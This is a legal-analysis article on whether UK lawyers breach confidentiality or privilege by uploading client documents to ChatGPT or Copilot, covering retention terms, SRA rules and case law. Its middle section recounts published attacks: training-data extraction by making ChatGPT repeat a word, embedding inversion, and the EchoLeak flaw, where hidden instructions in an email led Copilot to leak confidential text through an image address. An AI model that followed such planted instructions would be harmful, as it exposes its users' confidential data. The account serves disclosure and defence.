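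Software is open-source when its developer publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone inspect, change and reuse it. People also use the term more loosely for AI models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. ChatGPT is not open-source in either sense, and OpenAI keeps the weights of ChatGPT's models private. Microsoft's Copilot is also proprietary, so both tools are closed-source in the ordinary meaning of the term. According to Microsoft (2026), the version of Copilot for individuals uses models from OpenAI as well as from Microsoft and other developers.

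The judges wrote "open source" but meant a public AI tool, and Slaughter and May put the phrase in quotation marks. The mistake could still mislead a careful lawyer. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. A solicitor could run one offline on an office computer and summarise a client's letter without sending it to anyone. That is among the safest ways to use AI on a client's document, but the tribunal's warning, read literally, covers it.

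### The path of one letter

Suppose a solicitor using a free ChatGPT account with default settings uploads a Home Office letter refusing a client asylum and asks for a summary in plain English. The terms of late 2026 would apply, and they may differ from those in force when Mr Mohammed made his uploads in 2025 or earlier.

The solicitor's browser encrypts the letter and sends it to OpenAI's servers. Encryption prevents the broadband provider, or a stranger on the same wifi network, from reading the letter on the way. It does not hide the text from OpenAI, whose servers must decrypt it before the model can process it. After that, who can read the letter depends largely on OpenAI.

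Software extracts the words from the file and splits them into tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word or part of a longer one. Each token has a number in a fixed list, so the document becomes a string of numbers. This does not keep the text secret, because OpenAI has published such lists, and anyone with the numbers and the right list can restore the text.

The model then turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the fragment's meaning and its relation to the text around it. It uses the vectors to calculate the summary one token at a time. No person has to take part. The calculation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so if a stranger asks ChatGPT about the client a minute later, the model cannot draw on the solicitor's upload.

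But OpenAI also keeps a record outside the model. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it. ChatGPT can also save an uploaded file separately, in Library or Space, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. The solicitor and anyone else who gets into the account can read this material. OpenAI stores users' content on its own and its service providers' systems, in the United States and elsewhere.

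Some people at those companies can also read the letter. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff and contractors to look at users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It logs their access, and the contractors owe it duties of confidentiality. It asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

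OpenAI may also train its models on the letter. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI enables data sharing by default on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it commits to reducing the personal information in its training data, but not to removing all of it. If the letter remains after this filtering, training on it slightly adjusts the weights of a later model, and only then could its content influence answers to other users.

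When the solicitor deletes the chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. The exceptions are chats the company must keep for security or legal reasons, and text it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Deleting a chat does not undo training that has already taken place.

At every stage, a company and its contractors hold the letter, and the public cannot read it.

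### How settings and contracts change the path

A solicitor can opt out of training by turning off the setting "Improve the model for everyone", but this covers only new conversations. It does not delete saved chats or prevent staff from reading them for the other three purposes. If the user rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. A "temporary chat" gives more protection because OpenAI does not train on it or show it in the chat history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

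The business versions of ChatGPT are covered by a different contract. OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default, and it encrypts the data in storage and on the way to its servers. The firm's account administrators may be able to read what employees enter. On ChatGPT Enterprise, those administrators decide how long to keep conversations. On the cheaper plan for smaller organisations, formerly called Team and now Business, each user made that choice, according to OpenAI's 2025 description.

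Copilot is harder to describe because Microsoft has sold several products under the name. When the judges recommended "Microsoft Copilot" in November 2025, that was the name of the consumer app, and the main workplace product was Microsoft 365 Copilot. The judges presumably meant the workplace product, but read literally, their recommendation was for a service with many of ChatGPT's drawbacks. For the older version of the consumer app, Microsoft stores conversations for 18 months by default and trains on them unless the user opts out. It exempts users in several countries from training, but not users in Britain. Its staff may also review some conversations, and users cannot opt out of this. Microsoft tells users not to enter confidential information that they would not want it to use for these purposes.

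Microsoft changed the terms for consumer Copilot when it launched an updated app on 18 August 2026. It no longer uses prompts, responses or files from that app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. On this point, consumer Copilot now protects a document better than a personal ChatGPT account with default settings.

A firm that uses Copilot through work accounts gets what Microsoft calls enterprise data protection. Under these terms, Microsoft is a data processor, which means it handles the data on the firm's behalf, and it promises to use the data only as the firm instructs. It also keeps each customer's data separate. Microsoft states on an older page that its monitoring for abuse does not give its staff standing access to customers' data.

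| Service | Training on uploads | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro, default settings | Yes | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| The same, with training off | Not on new chats, unless the user rates an answer | Same |
| ChatGPT Business | Not by default | Each user controls it; up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The firm's administrators control it; up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
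| Consumer Copilot, older app | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default |
| Consumer Copilot, updated app | Not for foundation models | In the chat history, which the user can delete |
| Copilot with a work account | Not for foundation models | In the firm's own Microsoft 365 storage, under its retention policy |

Even a "closed" workplace tool sends text to several places. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how Copilot Chat, its basic workplace chatbot, handles prompts and files. Microsoft saves an uploaded file in the user's OneDrive, the firm's online file storage. It logs the prompt and the answer in Exchange, Microsoft's email system, where the firm's IT administrator can search them. When demand is high, it may process the text in another region. Microsoft commits to keeping European Union users' traffic within the EU, but Britain is no longer a member.

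Copilot may also search the web while composing an answer. It sends a short query, based on the prompt and sometimes on the uploaded file, to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which operates under separate terms. The query does not identify the user or the firm. But in Microsoft's example, a user asks about a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam, and the queries are "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". A lawyer who names a client in a prompt could therefore send that name to Bing. Firms can avoid this by turning web search off.

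Other companies may process the text too. Microsoft now offers models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, inside the workplace product, with Anthropic acting as Microsoft's subcontractor. A firm's administrators can switch these models off.

It has become harder to tell from a product's name which terms apply. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Microsoft had begun to merge its consumer and workplace Copilot apps. Microsoft keeps the data from the two types of account separate, but one app can now hold both accounts. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* warns that this makes it much easier to paste work material into a personal chat. Microsoft also offers home subscribers a version inside Word and Outlook, under its consumer services agreement. A sole practitioner who writes letters in Word on a home subscription could easily mistake this version for the product the tribunal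 approved.

### How uploads have reached other people

Material uploaded to an AI tool can become public even if the company's terms say it is stored privately. In the best-known exposure of ChatGPT conversations, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of them through Google at the end of July 2025. Users who created a link to share a conversation could also tick a box to make it "discoverable", and search engines then listed it. OpenAI withdrew the option within about a day and asked search engines to remove the results, but other people had already made copies. The news site 404 Media reported in August that one researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations.

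Some were professional, including one in Italian that Henk van Ess, a Dutch investigator, found by searching archived copies. The writer, who claimed to be a lawyer for an energy company, wanted to know how to get the lowest possible price in negotiations with an Amazonian community that the company planned to displace for a dam.

Those conversations were on the internet "in the public domain", to use the tribunal's phrase, but only because users had created a link and then ticked the box, not because they had uploaded a document. Many users evidently did not understand the consequences. The conversations were also few compared with the prompts ChatGPT received, which OpenAI put at about 2.5 billion a day that summer. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had a worse design. Forbes reported on 20 August 2025 that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, because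 users who pressed the share button were not clearly warned that it would publish them.

A software fault can expose text even when the user makes no such mistake. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some people the titles of other users' conversations, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug. A title such as "Asylum refusal letter" followed by a client's name would have disclosed that client's matter, though only to a few strangers and for a few hours.

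Litigation has affected far more conversations. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 an American judge ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including those users had deleted, but not chats on Enterprise. A small law firm that paid for Team, believing a business plan gave it control over deletion, was therefore in the same position as a free user.

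OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The company continued to store some data from April to September of that year, but it no longer had to keep conversations from the United Kingdom. If Mr Mohammed deleted any chats that summer, OpenAI probably had to keep them for a time. Only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data.

In November 2025, the judge in the same lawsuit ordered OpenAI to give its opponents a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that identified the users. A more senior judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it was separate from the data that OpenAI had preserved in 2025. The recipients are lawyers and experts bound by the court's confidentiality order, but they are still strangers to the people who wrote the conversations, and the details of an asylum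 claim may identify the person even after their name is removed.

### Whether a model can repeat a client's letter

If an uploaded document is used to train a model, the model can later reveal parts of it to other users. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for passages it had memorised. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 were exact copies of training data, and some of those contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

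Milad Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted training data from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while, it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced long passages from its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in usage fees.

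A single document usually leaves no trace in a model trained on it, but these results show that this is not guaranteed. Fields accepts the idea that a document leaves no trace as "broadly fair", but thinks it is legally irrelevant.

The risk to one client's letter is still small. Nasr's team confirmed its results by matching the extracted text against the public web, so the experiment did not show ChatGPT repeating anyone's private upload. Models are also far more likely to memorise text that occurs many times in the training data. In a Home Office letter, the standard paragraphs that officials use in thousands of other letters are the most likely to recur, while the client's own history may appear only once. To reach the public by this route, that history would have to pass OpenAI's filter, be memorised by the model and then appear in an answer to someone's question. No published study appears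 to have recovered a lawyer's confidential upload from a commercial chatbot in this way.

### Fields and the missing readable copy

Fields writes that a chatbot "keeps no copy in any form a person could open and read", because it converts text into vectors, also known as embeddings. He warns lawyers not to take comfort from this, since researchers can turn embeddings back into text.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University, 2023) describes a system trained to reconstruct text from its embedding. The system guesses the text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target and corrects the guess over several rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly, but the attacker needed to be able to use the same embedding model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Rishi Jha and colleagues,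 2025) removed that condition with a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. The method extracted information from as many as 80% of the documents in some tests, which included corporate emails.

However, Fields is wrong about what a chatbot service keeps. His statement is true of the model, which retains no copy of the letter after answering, but not of the service as a whole. OpenAI keeps the chat as ordinary text, which is why a user can reopen it months later, and it may also keep the original file. It keeps the relevant content of an uploaded file accessible for as long as the conversation exists, so someone who broke into the account could read the letter.

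Embeddings pose a greater risk when a service stores them in a searchable database, as many document-search tools do, because someone who stole only that database could reconstruct part of the text. In an ordinary upload to ChatGPT, such reconstruction is at most a secondary risk.

This error makes Fields's conclusion easier to reach. He argues that disclosure happens when a document passes to another company on that company's terms, and that the useful question is whether the provider may let a person see it. He draws support from *United States v Heppner*, an American decision that relied partly on a chatbot provider's privacy policy. OpenAI's consumer terms plainly allow people to see users' content, even after the user turns training off, so Fields's conclusion doesn't depend on a theory about vectors.

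He also overstates the protection in the workplace version of Copilot. He writes that its terms bar Microsoft from retaining the data, but Microsoft does store the prompts, answers and uploaded files, in the firm's own Microsoft 365 storage and under the firm's control. His larger point is still right, because that control comes from the contract.

### Copilot "without these risks"

The judges may have used "these risks" to mean only the risk of placing a client's document on the open internet. If so, the workplace product's terms support what they said. But a lawyer might read the phrase as an assurance that confidential material is safe in that product, and the product's record in 2025 and 2026 does not support that.

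In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Without the employee clicking on anything, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the employer's documents when the employee later asked about a related subject. It could then follow the instructions and write confidential text into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would request the image, which sent the text to the attacker. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it before the disclosure and said it had not affected any customers.

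Another fault affected the audit logs that firms use to see who has read a document. Zack Korman, who works for the security company Pistachio, reported in August 2025 that Copilot could summarise a file without logging it if the user asked it not to link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault but chose not to notify customers. A firm investigating a suspected leak from before the fix might therefore rely on an incomplete log.

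In January 2026, Microsoft discovered that Copilot was summarising emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders even when the emails were labelled "confidential" and the organisation had configured Copilot to exclude such emails. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. The company said that nobody gained access to information they were not already permitted to see.

Even when it works correctly, Microsoft 365 Copilot can show employees files they were not meant to see. It draws on a firm's emails and files through a service called Microsoft Graph. A draft assessment by the ICO (2024) of its own plans to use Copilot compares this service to a bridge between users and their data. Copilot follows the permissions on each file, but many organisations have set these too loosely, so an answer may now draw on a folder that an employee could always open but would never have found. This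 is serious for a law firm that acts for clients with competing interests and must keep one team from seeing another's papers. The basic Copilot Chat carries less of this risk because it has access only to what the user gives it, unless the firm connects it to more.

None of these faults is known to have made a client's document public, and only EchoLeak could have sent one outside the firm. Ordinary email and cloud storage, which lawyers use every day, have similar weaknesses. A firm that chooses Copilot gets stronger promises about its data and more control over it, but still has to set permissions properly and add its own safeguards.

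A lawyer who uploads a letter to a consumer chatbot gives a readable copy to an outside company. The company's staff may look at it, its developers may train models on it, and the company's opponents in court may obtain it. The warning in paragraph 21 is therefore sound, and the judges were right to distinguish this from using a service under a business contract. But they were wrong to describe the copy as being in the public domain, because members of the public cannot read it unless, for example, the user publishes a link or there is a security failure.

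## Whether an upload breaches the duty of confidentiality

The judges may have been right that uploading a confidential document to ChatGPT breaches confidentiality, even though ChatGPT does not normally publish what its users upload. A lawyer can breach the duty by telling just one person, or by letting one company use the information for its own purposes.

### Where the duty comes from

Paragraph 6.3 of the SRA's two codes of conduct, one for individuals and one for firms, requires solicitors to keep the affairs of current and former clients confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. The SRA's guidance on the paragraph, *Confidentiality of client information*, extends this duty to information from any source. The duty continues after the client's death, and support staff and consultants owe it too.

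A separate rule for immigration advisers applied to Mr Mohammed's work at TMF. The Immigration Advice Authority's *Code of Standards 2024* (2024) permits disclosure only if confidentiality would conflict with the law or the code, or if the client "explicitly authorises" it. This wording makes it harder than the SRA's does to argue that a client agreed by implication.

The lawyer's contract with the client also contains a promise of confidentiality, even if unwritten. A business can break such a promise by passing information to a single trusted recipient, as the High Court found in *Primary Group (UK) Ltd and others v Royal Bank of Scotland plc* (2014). The bank had given accountants' reports about a customer to an insurer in its own group, which competed with some of the customer's businesses. It wanted the insurer's expert opinion and told the recipients to keep the reports confidential.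 Mr Justice Arnold held that the bank had still breached its contract, but the customer could recover only a small sum, based on what the bank would have paid an independent insurance expert. The insurer was not liable, because its staff were entitled to assume that senior bankers were acting properly.

Even without a contract, a duty can arise in equity, a body of law that judges developed to prevent unfair conduct. The leading case is the High Court's *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), about an inventor who showed his moped engine to a manufacturer. The talks collapsed, and the manufacturer brought out its own moped with a piston of his design. Mr Justice Megarry said that a claim for breach of confidence normally needs three elements:

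1. The information is confidential in nature, which excludes anything that is already public knowledge.
2. The recipient obtained it in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who supplied it.

As Farrer & Co's *Information Matters* notes, the House of Lords and the Supreme Court have endorsed this test. A client's private papers held by a solicitor easily satisfy the first two elements. The third requires only unauthorised use, which covers much more than publication. Megarry left open whether the claimant must always show detriment.

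Solicitors owe a particularly strict duty of confidentiality. In the House of Lords case *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the accountancy firm KPMG accepted that the court should treat it like a solicitor. KPMG had supported Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, in a lawsuit and learned a great deal about his assets. It then agreed to help a Brunei government agency trace money, which set it against him. KPMG tried to keep anyone who held his confidential information off the new work, and gave the project its own room and computer servers. But the Lords, then the highest UK court, stopped the work because some risk to his information remained. According to the law report in The Independent, reasonable precautions are not enough, because the adviser must actually keep the information secret. The risk need not be substantial, but it must be real and not "merely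 fanciful or theoretical", as Lord Millett put it in a passage quoted in the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*.

*Bolkiah* therefore gives little help to a solicitor who says they took care and a chatbot leaked the document anyway. But it does not establish that sending a document to an outside computer always breaches confidentiality. The Lords were dealing with an adviser who had changed sides, and Lord Hope was concerned that someone might use the information against the former client, whereas a software company is not usually the client's opponent.

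### When no person reads the document

Suppose a solicitor uses ChatGPT to polish a draft email and then deletes the conversation, and nobody at OpenAI opens it. The solicitor could argue that they have disclosed nothing, because no other person has learned the confidential information.

*Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a dispute about misdirected post that reached the Court of Appeal, gives some support for this. A pension administrator had sent more than 750 statements for members of the Sussex Police pension scheme to out-of-date addresses, and most were never recovered. In the High Court, Mr Justice Nicklin allowed only 14 claims to continue, because only those claimants had an arguable case that a stranger had opened and read their statement. He called the unopened letters a near miss. The Court of Appeal disagreed with him about data protection law, holding that the officers did not have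 to prove disclosure. But they had not appealed against his ruling on misuse of private information, a privacy claim that grew out of the law of confidence.

The comparison with an unopened letter is limited because ChatGPT processes every word of an upload at the lawyer's request, while nobody did anything with the contents of those envelopes. A client could also sue for breach of contract, as the bank's customer did, and a professional regulator does not need to show that anyone suffered a loss. Mr Justice Nicklin accepted that putting data at risk matters more in a regulatory setting. He said, for example, that a person who leaves an unencrypted laptop on a train may face regulatory action even if it comes back untouched.

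The provider's use of the text is a firmer basis for finding a breach. Citing *Bolkiah*, the SRA tells solicitors that without consent they must not use a client's information, or cause others to use it, "otherwise than for the client's benefit". Improving an email to the client arguably meets that condition, but training a commercial AI model does not, even when no employee reads the text. A solicitor who uploads a letter to a personal ChatGPT account with the default settings therefore lets OpenAI use it for OpenAI's own benefit, and loses control over whether its staff read it. On this reasoning, the breach happens on upload, and the number of people who later read the letter affects only how serious the breach is.

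No English court appears to have decided whether an upload counts as disclosure if only software has processed it. The argument based on the provider's own use of the text does not depend on the answer.

### Translators, typists and cloud storage

Solicitors have always shared client papers with other people. Solicitors Journal's *Wildcard regulators* points out that clerks had access to them before there were computers, and that IT consultants can in theory see everything on a firm's system. A translator reads an asylum seeker's statement, an outside typist hears a dictated letter, and an email host may hold thousands of client messages that none of its employees read. All of this can be lawful, so whether a breach has occurred cannot depend on whether a person reads the document.

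Sharing client information with suppliers is acceptable because of consent, contract and control. A client who speaks no English will usually understand why the solicitor needs a translator, and can agree to one. Clients are less likely to think about where a firm stores its files, so the SRA suggests explaining such arrangements in the firm's terms of engagement. It has taken this view of suppliers for years. New Law Journal's *Third party access* (2015) reported guidance that firms might need the client's permission before sharing information with services such as translators. Legal Futures' *SRA warns firms of confidentiality risk from law firm M&A* reported that the regulator expected firms to show that clients had agreed to how their information was stored.

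The contract limits what the supplier may do with the papers, and control lets the firm decide who sees them and when to retrieve or destroy them. SCL's *SRA Guidance on the Cloud* (2013) describes the SRA's concern that firms were using cloud companies without investigating them properly. The SRA treated cloud computing as outsourcing and was particularly worried about American providers.

A personal ChatGPT account is harder to justify than these services. The client usually does not know about it, and the standard terms let the provider read the text and train its models on it. The lawyer can delete the chat but cannot undo any training already done on it. The account resembles a typing service that reserves the right to study its customers' letters to improve its business, and few solicitors would send a client's letter to such a service without asking the client first.

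The Immigration Advice Authority (IAA) may be stricter still. Its *Code of Standards 2024 Guidance Notes* (2024) require an adviser to get the client's written consent before outsourcing part of a case, and to use only suppliers with the appropriate regulation or legal permission. The notes also count explaining a Home Office letter to a client as immigration advice, which unregulated staff may not give. Mr Mohammed used ChatGPT to summarise such letters for clients. If a chatbot counts as an outside agent, he needed written consent, and OpenAI probably could not have qualified as a supplier. But the notes do not mention AI, and an adviser who checks and sends the summary could reasonably argue that ChatGPT was only a tool.

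A firm can breach confidentiality without publishing client information, as the SRA's disciplinary record confirms. SRA guidance describes a firm that received a large fine in 2018 for showing unredacted documents from more than 7,000 client files to another firm that was considering buying it, without the clients' knowledge. The prospective buyer was also fined, even though its solicitors owed professional duties of their own.

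The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published in August, quotes the tribunal's sentence about the public domain and says that using AI tools in this way "will likely breach client confidentiality". But the conditions it then sets do not depend on that sentence. Client data must stay in a secure environment, away from unauthorised third parties, and the provider must not train on it without explicit authority or keep it longer than necessary. A personal ChatGPT account with default settings fails the condition on training, while a workplace tool can meet all the conditions if the firm has the right contract and configures the tool properly. The notice warns that paid products may also lack the necessary safeguards.

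### The emails and the Home Office letters

Mr Mohammed's draft emails are easier to assess than his other kind of document. They explained Home Office decisions to clients, so they contained his professional advice as well as facts about the clients' cases. Putting the emails into a personal ChatGPT account with default settings would have breached both regulators' rules unless the clients had consented.

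A lawyer cannot justify uploading the Home Office letters on the ground that the Home Office wrote them and already knows what they contain. Guidance from both the SRA and the Immigration Advice Authority applies the duty to information that a third party supplies in connection with the case. The defence would also fail in equity, because a fact is not public knowledge merely because the client's opponent knows it.

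In an asylum case, disclosure to the authorities of the country the applicant fled may be more dangerous than disclosure to the opposing party. A refusal letter can describe the applicant's political activity, religion or sexuality, and name relatives who still live in that country. If the authorities learned of the claim, they could punish the relatives, or the applicant after a forced return. The Upper Tribunal plainly had such dangers in mind for its own documents, because it kept UK's name secret in an appeal about protection from harm and described UK as particularly vulnerable. A leak from ChatGPT to a hostile government is unlikely, but the harm could be grave and irreversible.

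In these letters, officials quote immigration rules, published policy and reports on conditions in other countries, and a lawyer can paste those passages into a chatbot without breaching any confidence. In *Coco*, Mr Justice Megarry said that someone who receives information that is partly public and partly private must separate the two and take no advantage of the private part. He also doubted that equity would protect "trivial tittle-tattle". A refusal based on a missing bank statement is less sensitive than one that describes torture, but neither professional code excuses a disclosure because the facts are minor.

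### Training off, names removed and informed consent

The lawyer has a stronger defence if they turned training off before the upload, because training is the clearest example of using the information for someone else's benefit. But the provider still stores the conversation and its staff may read it, so the lawyer needs authority to share the documents. The defence is even stronger if a business contract limits the provider to acting on the firm's instructions. That arrangement is close to ordinary cloud storage, and a breach is hard to argue if the firm has told clients about it in its terms.

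Many lawyers are still unsure whether they may upload client documents to AI tools. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, describes this uncertainty among lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and its competitor Claude useful and fairly cheap.

Removing names can fully prevent a breach of confidentiality if it makes the client unidentifiable. In the 1999 Source Informatics case, the Court of Appeal allowed pharmacists to sell information about prescriptions after removing the patients' identities. According to CMS Law-Now's *Identical Information* (2000), the court held that patients had no right to control the use of this information as long as their privacy was not at risk. Swan Turton's *Anonymised medical data not protected by law of confidence* notes that the information was not in the public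 domain, but the court considered personal privacy the law's only concern in that situation.

*Betrayal of Confidence in the Court of Appeal*, an academic article, argues that the decision's central principle has no basis in earlier cases. In the High Court dispute over the bank's reports, Mr Justice Arnold also expressed doubts about the decision when he considered how to determine whether a recipient owes a duty of confidence. The pharmacists' duty arose in equity, but a solicitor is also bound by a contract with the client and a professional code, either of which may forbid more than equity does.

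The practical difficulty is greater. A prescription without a name looks like many others, but an asylum claim describes events in the client's life that may identify them. If a solicitor deleted the name from a letter about a journalist arrested in a small town after writing about a particular mayor, anyone who knows the town could probably still identify the journalist. The Home Office reference number, travel dates or file name may also identify the client, and the solicitor's account details identify the firm. To protect the client, the solicitor would have to remove or blur so much that the summary might no longer be useful. Anonymising works much better for a general question, such as how to explain an appeal deadline in plain English.

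Informed consent is the strongest justification for an upload, because both codes allow a client to authorise disclosure. The SRA says the client must know who will receive the information, when and for what purpose. Its final test is whether the client, if asked, would say that they had agreed, "rather than being surprised or concerned or not having understood". A line about "modern technology" in the terms of engagement would probably fail that test if the lawyer used a consumer chatbot. A clear explanation of a secure workplace tool might pass, and clients may be less surprised as they become used to AI.

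Client consent does not remove every problem. Before asking for it, the solicitor should consider whether there is another way to achieve the purpose and whether disclosure could harm the client's interests. To summarise a document or improve an email, the firm can usually use a closed AI tool or do the work itself. Immigration clients may also have limited English, be traumatised or feel unable to refuse the person handling their case. The solicitor would have to explain, through an interpreter if necessary, that a foreign company may store the client's account of their persecution and that its staff may read it, and a client who understood this might reasonably refuse.

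## Whether an upload destroys legal privilege

A lawyer who uploads a client's papers without permission risks professional discipline. But the client bears any loss of privilege, and may have to show an opponent the lawyer's private advice because of an upload the client never knew about. No English court appears to have decided such a case. Judges have, however, dealt for decades with privileged documents that someone lent to an ally, sent to the wrong solicitor or leaked to a newspaper, and most of their rulings protect the client more than the tribunal's statement on uploads would.

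### What there was to lose

Of the two kinds of document Mr Mohammed put into ChatGPT, only his draft emails to clients were likely to be privileged. They explained Home Office decisions, which is normally legal advice. It probably does not matter that they were drafts. Osborne Clarke describes a "working papers" rule, under which legal advice privilege generally covers what a lawyer writes while advising a client, even if the client never receives it. The rule is not fully settled, and some cases suggest it covers only papers that reveal the nature of the advice, but a draft explaining why the Home Office refused an application would usually do that.

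Mr Mohammed's qualifications may matter more. Legal advice privilege covers only advice from members of the legal profession, and an IAA-regulated adviser need not be a solicitor or barrister. Mr Mohammed was also a solicitor, so his clients have a better claim. Clients of an adviser without that qualification may have no legal advice privilege to lose unless a statute grants it, though litigation privilege could still protect documents made for an appeal. The Upper Tribunal addressed its warning to "any regulated legal professional or firm" and did not raise the point.

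The Home Office's letters had no privilege to waive. An adviser's notes on such a letter can be privileged, however, as a High Court dispute about phone hacking illustrates. In 2007 David Brown, a former journalist, was suing MGN, the publisher of the Mirror newspapers, for unfair dismissal. He served a witness statement describing how his old paper had obtained stories from celebrities' voicemail, and Marcus Partington, one of MGN's in-house lawyers, wrote a note in the margin of one copy. In later litigation before Mr Justice Norris (2019), *Winstone & Ors v MGB Ltd*, both sides accepted that the note had been privileged when written.

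A refusal letter with a solicitor's view of the appeal written beside each paragraph is in the same position. The prompt a solicitor types when uploading a clean copy may also be. Asking whether paragraph 14 misstates the law reveals what the solicitor is thinking, while "Summarise this" does not.

### Waiver without the client

Lawyers often use the word "waiver" for any loss of privilege. Capital Law writes that a loss of confidentiality "will result in privilege being waived". Judges distinguish waiver from loss of confidentiality more carefully when the difference could affect the result. In *SL Claimants v Tesco Plc* (2019), a lawsuit over Tesco's overstated profits, investors wanted to see a note of an interview with Kay Majid, one of the company's senior lawyers. Mr Justice Hildyard recorded that nobody was alleging waiver, and considered only whether the note was still confidential.

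The privilege belongs to the client, so a lawyer can waive it only with the client's authority. A solicitor conducting a lawsuit usually appears to have that authority, so an opponent who receives a document from the solicitor in the ordinary course of the case can often rely on that appearance. An unauthorised upload is different because the lawyer is trying to improve a paragraph, and OpenAI is not the client's opponent and has no reason to care whether the client means to waive privilege.

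According to a digest of *Derby and Co Ltd And Others v Weldon And Others (No 10)*, reported in 1991, the basis for finding a waiver is fairness to the opponent. For example, a party who shows the court the helpful half of a letter of advice may have to produce the rest. The Home Office suffers no comparable unfairness when an applicant's solicitor uses ChatGPT behind the scenes, because it has seen none of the advice and nobody has used the advice against it.

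Companies face a similar problem with their own staff. In the Law Gazette, Peter Lee imagines an employee outside the legal department who forwards a privileged email chain to a personal account, then pastes it into a public AI tool to prepare a briefing for managers. Lee thinks this may break the circle of confidentiality. A waiver would be harder to establish, because an ordinary employee has no power to give up the company's rights.

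The tribunal's word "waive" therefore suits a client who uploads a letter from their solicitor much better than a solicitor who uploads it without asking the client. The same is true of the SRA's later phrase, "permanently waived". If an unauthorised upload ends privilege at all, it must be because the document is no longer confidential.

### Sharing a document for a limited purpose

A client can deliberately show a privileged document to an outsider and still keep the privilege. The Court of Appeal accepted a version of this in *City of Gotha v Sotheby's and Another* (1997). According to a short digest of the case, a party that waived privilege during disclosure in one set of proceedings had not waived it generally.

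*Berezovsky v Hine*, a Court of Appeal decision from 2011, is a fuller example. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal on limited waiver of privilege* (2011) sets out the facts. Boris Berezovsky, a Russian oligarch, was suing Roman Abramovich. Mr Berezovsky's solicitors sent copies of draft witness statements they had prepared to the solicitors of his business associate, Mr Patarkatsishvili, partly to help with Mr Patarkatsishvili's evidence in his asylum claim and partly to make sure that the evidence in the two cases did not conflict. Mr Patarkatsishvili died in 2008. Mr Berezovsky later sued the beneficiaries of his estate, who wanted to use the drafts against him.

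The first judge would have let the family use the drafts, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because Mr Berezovsky's side had sent them for those two purposes only. Nobody had written that restriction down, but the judges inferred it because the drafts were obviously sensitive and the two men were allies at the time. They left open whether the family could use the drafts in parts of the case where Mr Abramovich would not see them. HSF Kramer concludes more generally that a person can show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence and keep the privilege against everyone else, and sometimes even against the outsider.

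A solicitor who uploads a letter also has the limited purpose of getting a better draft. But Mr Patarkatsishvili's solicitors must have understood that the papers were sensitive, whereas OpenAI has told its users in advance what it may do with their uploads. A court could not easily infer a restriction that contradicts those written terms. HSF Kramer advises anyone sharing a privileged document to state the purpose and, ideally, get the recipient to agree to it. Nobody can do that on a consumer sign-up page, though a business contract for an AI service does something close to it.

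In another respect, the client of such a solicitor has an easier task than Mr Berezovsky, who was trying to stop the recipients themselves from using the drafts. The client will normally be resisting someone who has never seen the letter, such as the Home Office.

Tesco was in that position too, having given the note of Ms Majid's interview to the Serious Fraud Office under a limited waiver. The investors did not argue that this entitled them to see the note. They relied on a later criminal hearing, where a barrister read the first paragraph aloud and invited the judge to read three pages to himself. Tesco's own counsel also read out short extracts. Mr Justice Hildyard held that the nine-page note was still confidential. Some of the information in a document can become public without the whole document losing its protection, and he treated the point at which that protection is lost as a matter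 of degree. This would help a client if a software fault exposed only the title of a chat, or if an AI model repeated a single sentence from a letter.

### Mistakes, leaks and four hours online

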